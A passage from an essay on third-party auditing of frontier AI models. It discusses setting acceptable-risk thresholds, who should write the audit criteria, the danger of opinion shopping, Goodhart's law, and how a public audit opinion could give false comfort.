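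To justify a common score, somebody would have to establish how much risk is acceptable and what test result corresponds to that much risk.

Suppose a legislature decides that AI may add at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a successful biological attack, and experts expect 20 groups to attempt one each year. For small probabilities:

added chance allowed per attempt = yearly limit / number of attempts = (1/100,000) / 20 = 1 in 2 million

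Even if researchers could safely imitate such attacks, they would need about six million independent attempts without a success to show with 95% confidence that the chance was below that limit. A laboratory study with 100 volunteers is far too small. Experts would have to estimate the chance from results on easier tasks, and they would probably disagree about how strongly success at those tasks indicates that a real attack would succeed.

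Scientists can work on the second question, but they have no special authority over the first, and accountants have none over either. A legislature, or a regulator it supervises, is better placed to decide how much risk is acceptable, because voters can remove the people responsible. This is still imperfect, since a model released in California could harm people in Korea, who have no vote there. Governments could agree on a common limit, but that would probably take years.

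Until both questions are settled, a common score could serve as a provisional rule. A firm could check whether a developer met it, but should not describe a passing model as acceptably safe in its opinion.

### Who should write the criteria

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics and decide what counts as success or failure, rather than validate methods the company has picked. They worry that a narrow scope lets a company keep a commitment in form but not in substance. They also want criteria fixed before each audit, and an oversight body modelled on the PCAOB that would set baseline standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be a non-profit, but a government would give final approval to its standards. Many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could have a say in appointing the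 board.

If auditors are free to set their own criteria, Merrow's auditor might demand 2,000 attempts at a test while a competitor's accepts 100. Readers couldn't then compare the two opinions, and other developers would learn to hire the less demanding auditor. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger of "opinion shopping". It seems best to fix the criteria for everyone and let auditors choose how they gather evidence. An auditor who considers a required test too easy could run a harder one and report the result separately from the opinion, which ISAE 3000 permits.

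Accounting Today reports that, in the paper by the AICPA and CPA Canada, either the responsible party or the engaging party may select the criteria, and the engaging party determines whether they suit its purposes. A developer that hires its own auditor could therefore do both.

The paper also urges accountants to actively help shape criteria for AI. They would be useful because they can spot a sentence that two teams would read differently, but they can't tell whether a biology test is hard enough. CalCPA's *Building Trust in Emerging Systems* (2026) asks California's policymakers to build AI assurance on the profession's existing framework, which still lacks criteria for AI risk. The Center for Audit Quality argues that auditors of listed companies can help improve public trust where it is lacking. Both organizations represent people who would be paid for the work.

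The IAASB's latest guidance on AI does not fill this gap. Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026) explains that the guidance, which began to appear in November 2026, concerns AI tools that auditors use in their own work. It is non-authoritative and adds no requirements.

Brown reports that Virginia ordered a legislative commission to study whether independent organisations could verify AI models and whether metrics for risk exist. The law set a deadline of November 1, 2026, for the report. A regulator can make criteria compulsory and consult the public, but it may lack people who have worked on frontier models. Industry groups have those people, but their members would be writing the standards for their own audits.

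None of these groups should write the whole set alone. A reasonable division would be:

- Legislators decide how much risk is acceptable and which deviations are always material.
- Independent scientists choose the tests and revise the schedule.
- Accountants check whether different teams reach similar results.
- Developers supply records and comment in public, but do not vote.
- An independent body publishes the drafts, answers the comments and sends the final text to the government for approval.

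Before anyone relied on the result, the body could have two firms separately reach a conclusion from the same developer's records. Brundage and colleagues suggest agreement between auditors as one measure of audit quality. If the firms disagreed about Merrow 5, the body would know which words to rewrite. In the meantime, a regulator or an independent board committee could adopt draft criteria for a single engagement, as long as the report stated that they served a special purpose.

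### Objections to fixed criteria

One objection is that developers will do only what the wording of the criteria requires. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the tendency of people to pursue a measure at the expense of what it was supposed to measure. Merrow's safety officer, for example, could satisfy the release criterion by signing a 200-page report three minutes after receiving it.

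Auditors can make this harder with unannounced drills and searches for missing incidents, which test more than paperwork. The auditor could also report how long the officer had each evaluation, how many the officer sent back, and how often staff objected. These figures would not prove that the officer thought carefully, but a reader who learned that all eight approvals took three minutes would have reason to question them. No criterion can fully solve this problem, because an auditor can check a decision's timing and inputs more easily than its quality.

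Another objection is that criteria will be out of date within months. A test written in January may be too easy for a model released in September, while standards can take years to revise. The objection is weaker against a rule that testing must finish before release, because that rule would still make sense if every test changed.

The criteria can therefore have two parts. The rules about decisions could stay in force for several years, while the scientists revise and date the test schedule every three months. The report would name the version of the schedule that applied to each model. Brundage and colleagues similarly distinguish durable goals from evolving practices.

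The validity conditions that Brundage and colleagues propose could help with changes made after the period an opinion covers. If Merrow connected a new tool to its model in March 2028, the criteria could require it to publish, within five business days, a notice that the 2027 opinion does not cover the change. The next year's auditor could check that it did. Somebody still has to decide which changes require a notice. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this, so the first list will probably contain mistakes.

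The hardest objection to answer is that an opinion could give false comfort. Merrow could receive an accurate opinion and announce that auditors had "cleared" its models. The auditor can print the limits beside the opinion, name the thresholds, and refuse the engagement if Merrow plans to use the report this way.

These measures help people who open the report, but most people will only see the announcement. Before allowing public opinions, the issuing body could show a sample report and a typical press release to several hundred people and ask whether the auditor had found the models safe. If many still said yes after the text was rewritten, it would be better to give the opinion only to regulators and boards and publish a table of findings instead.
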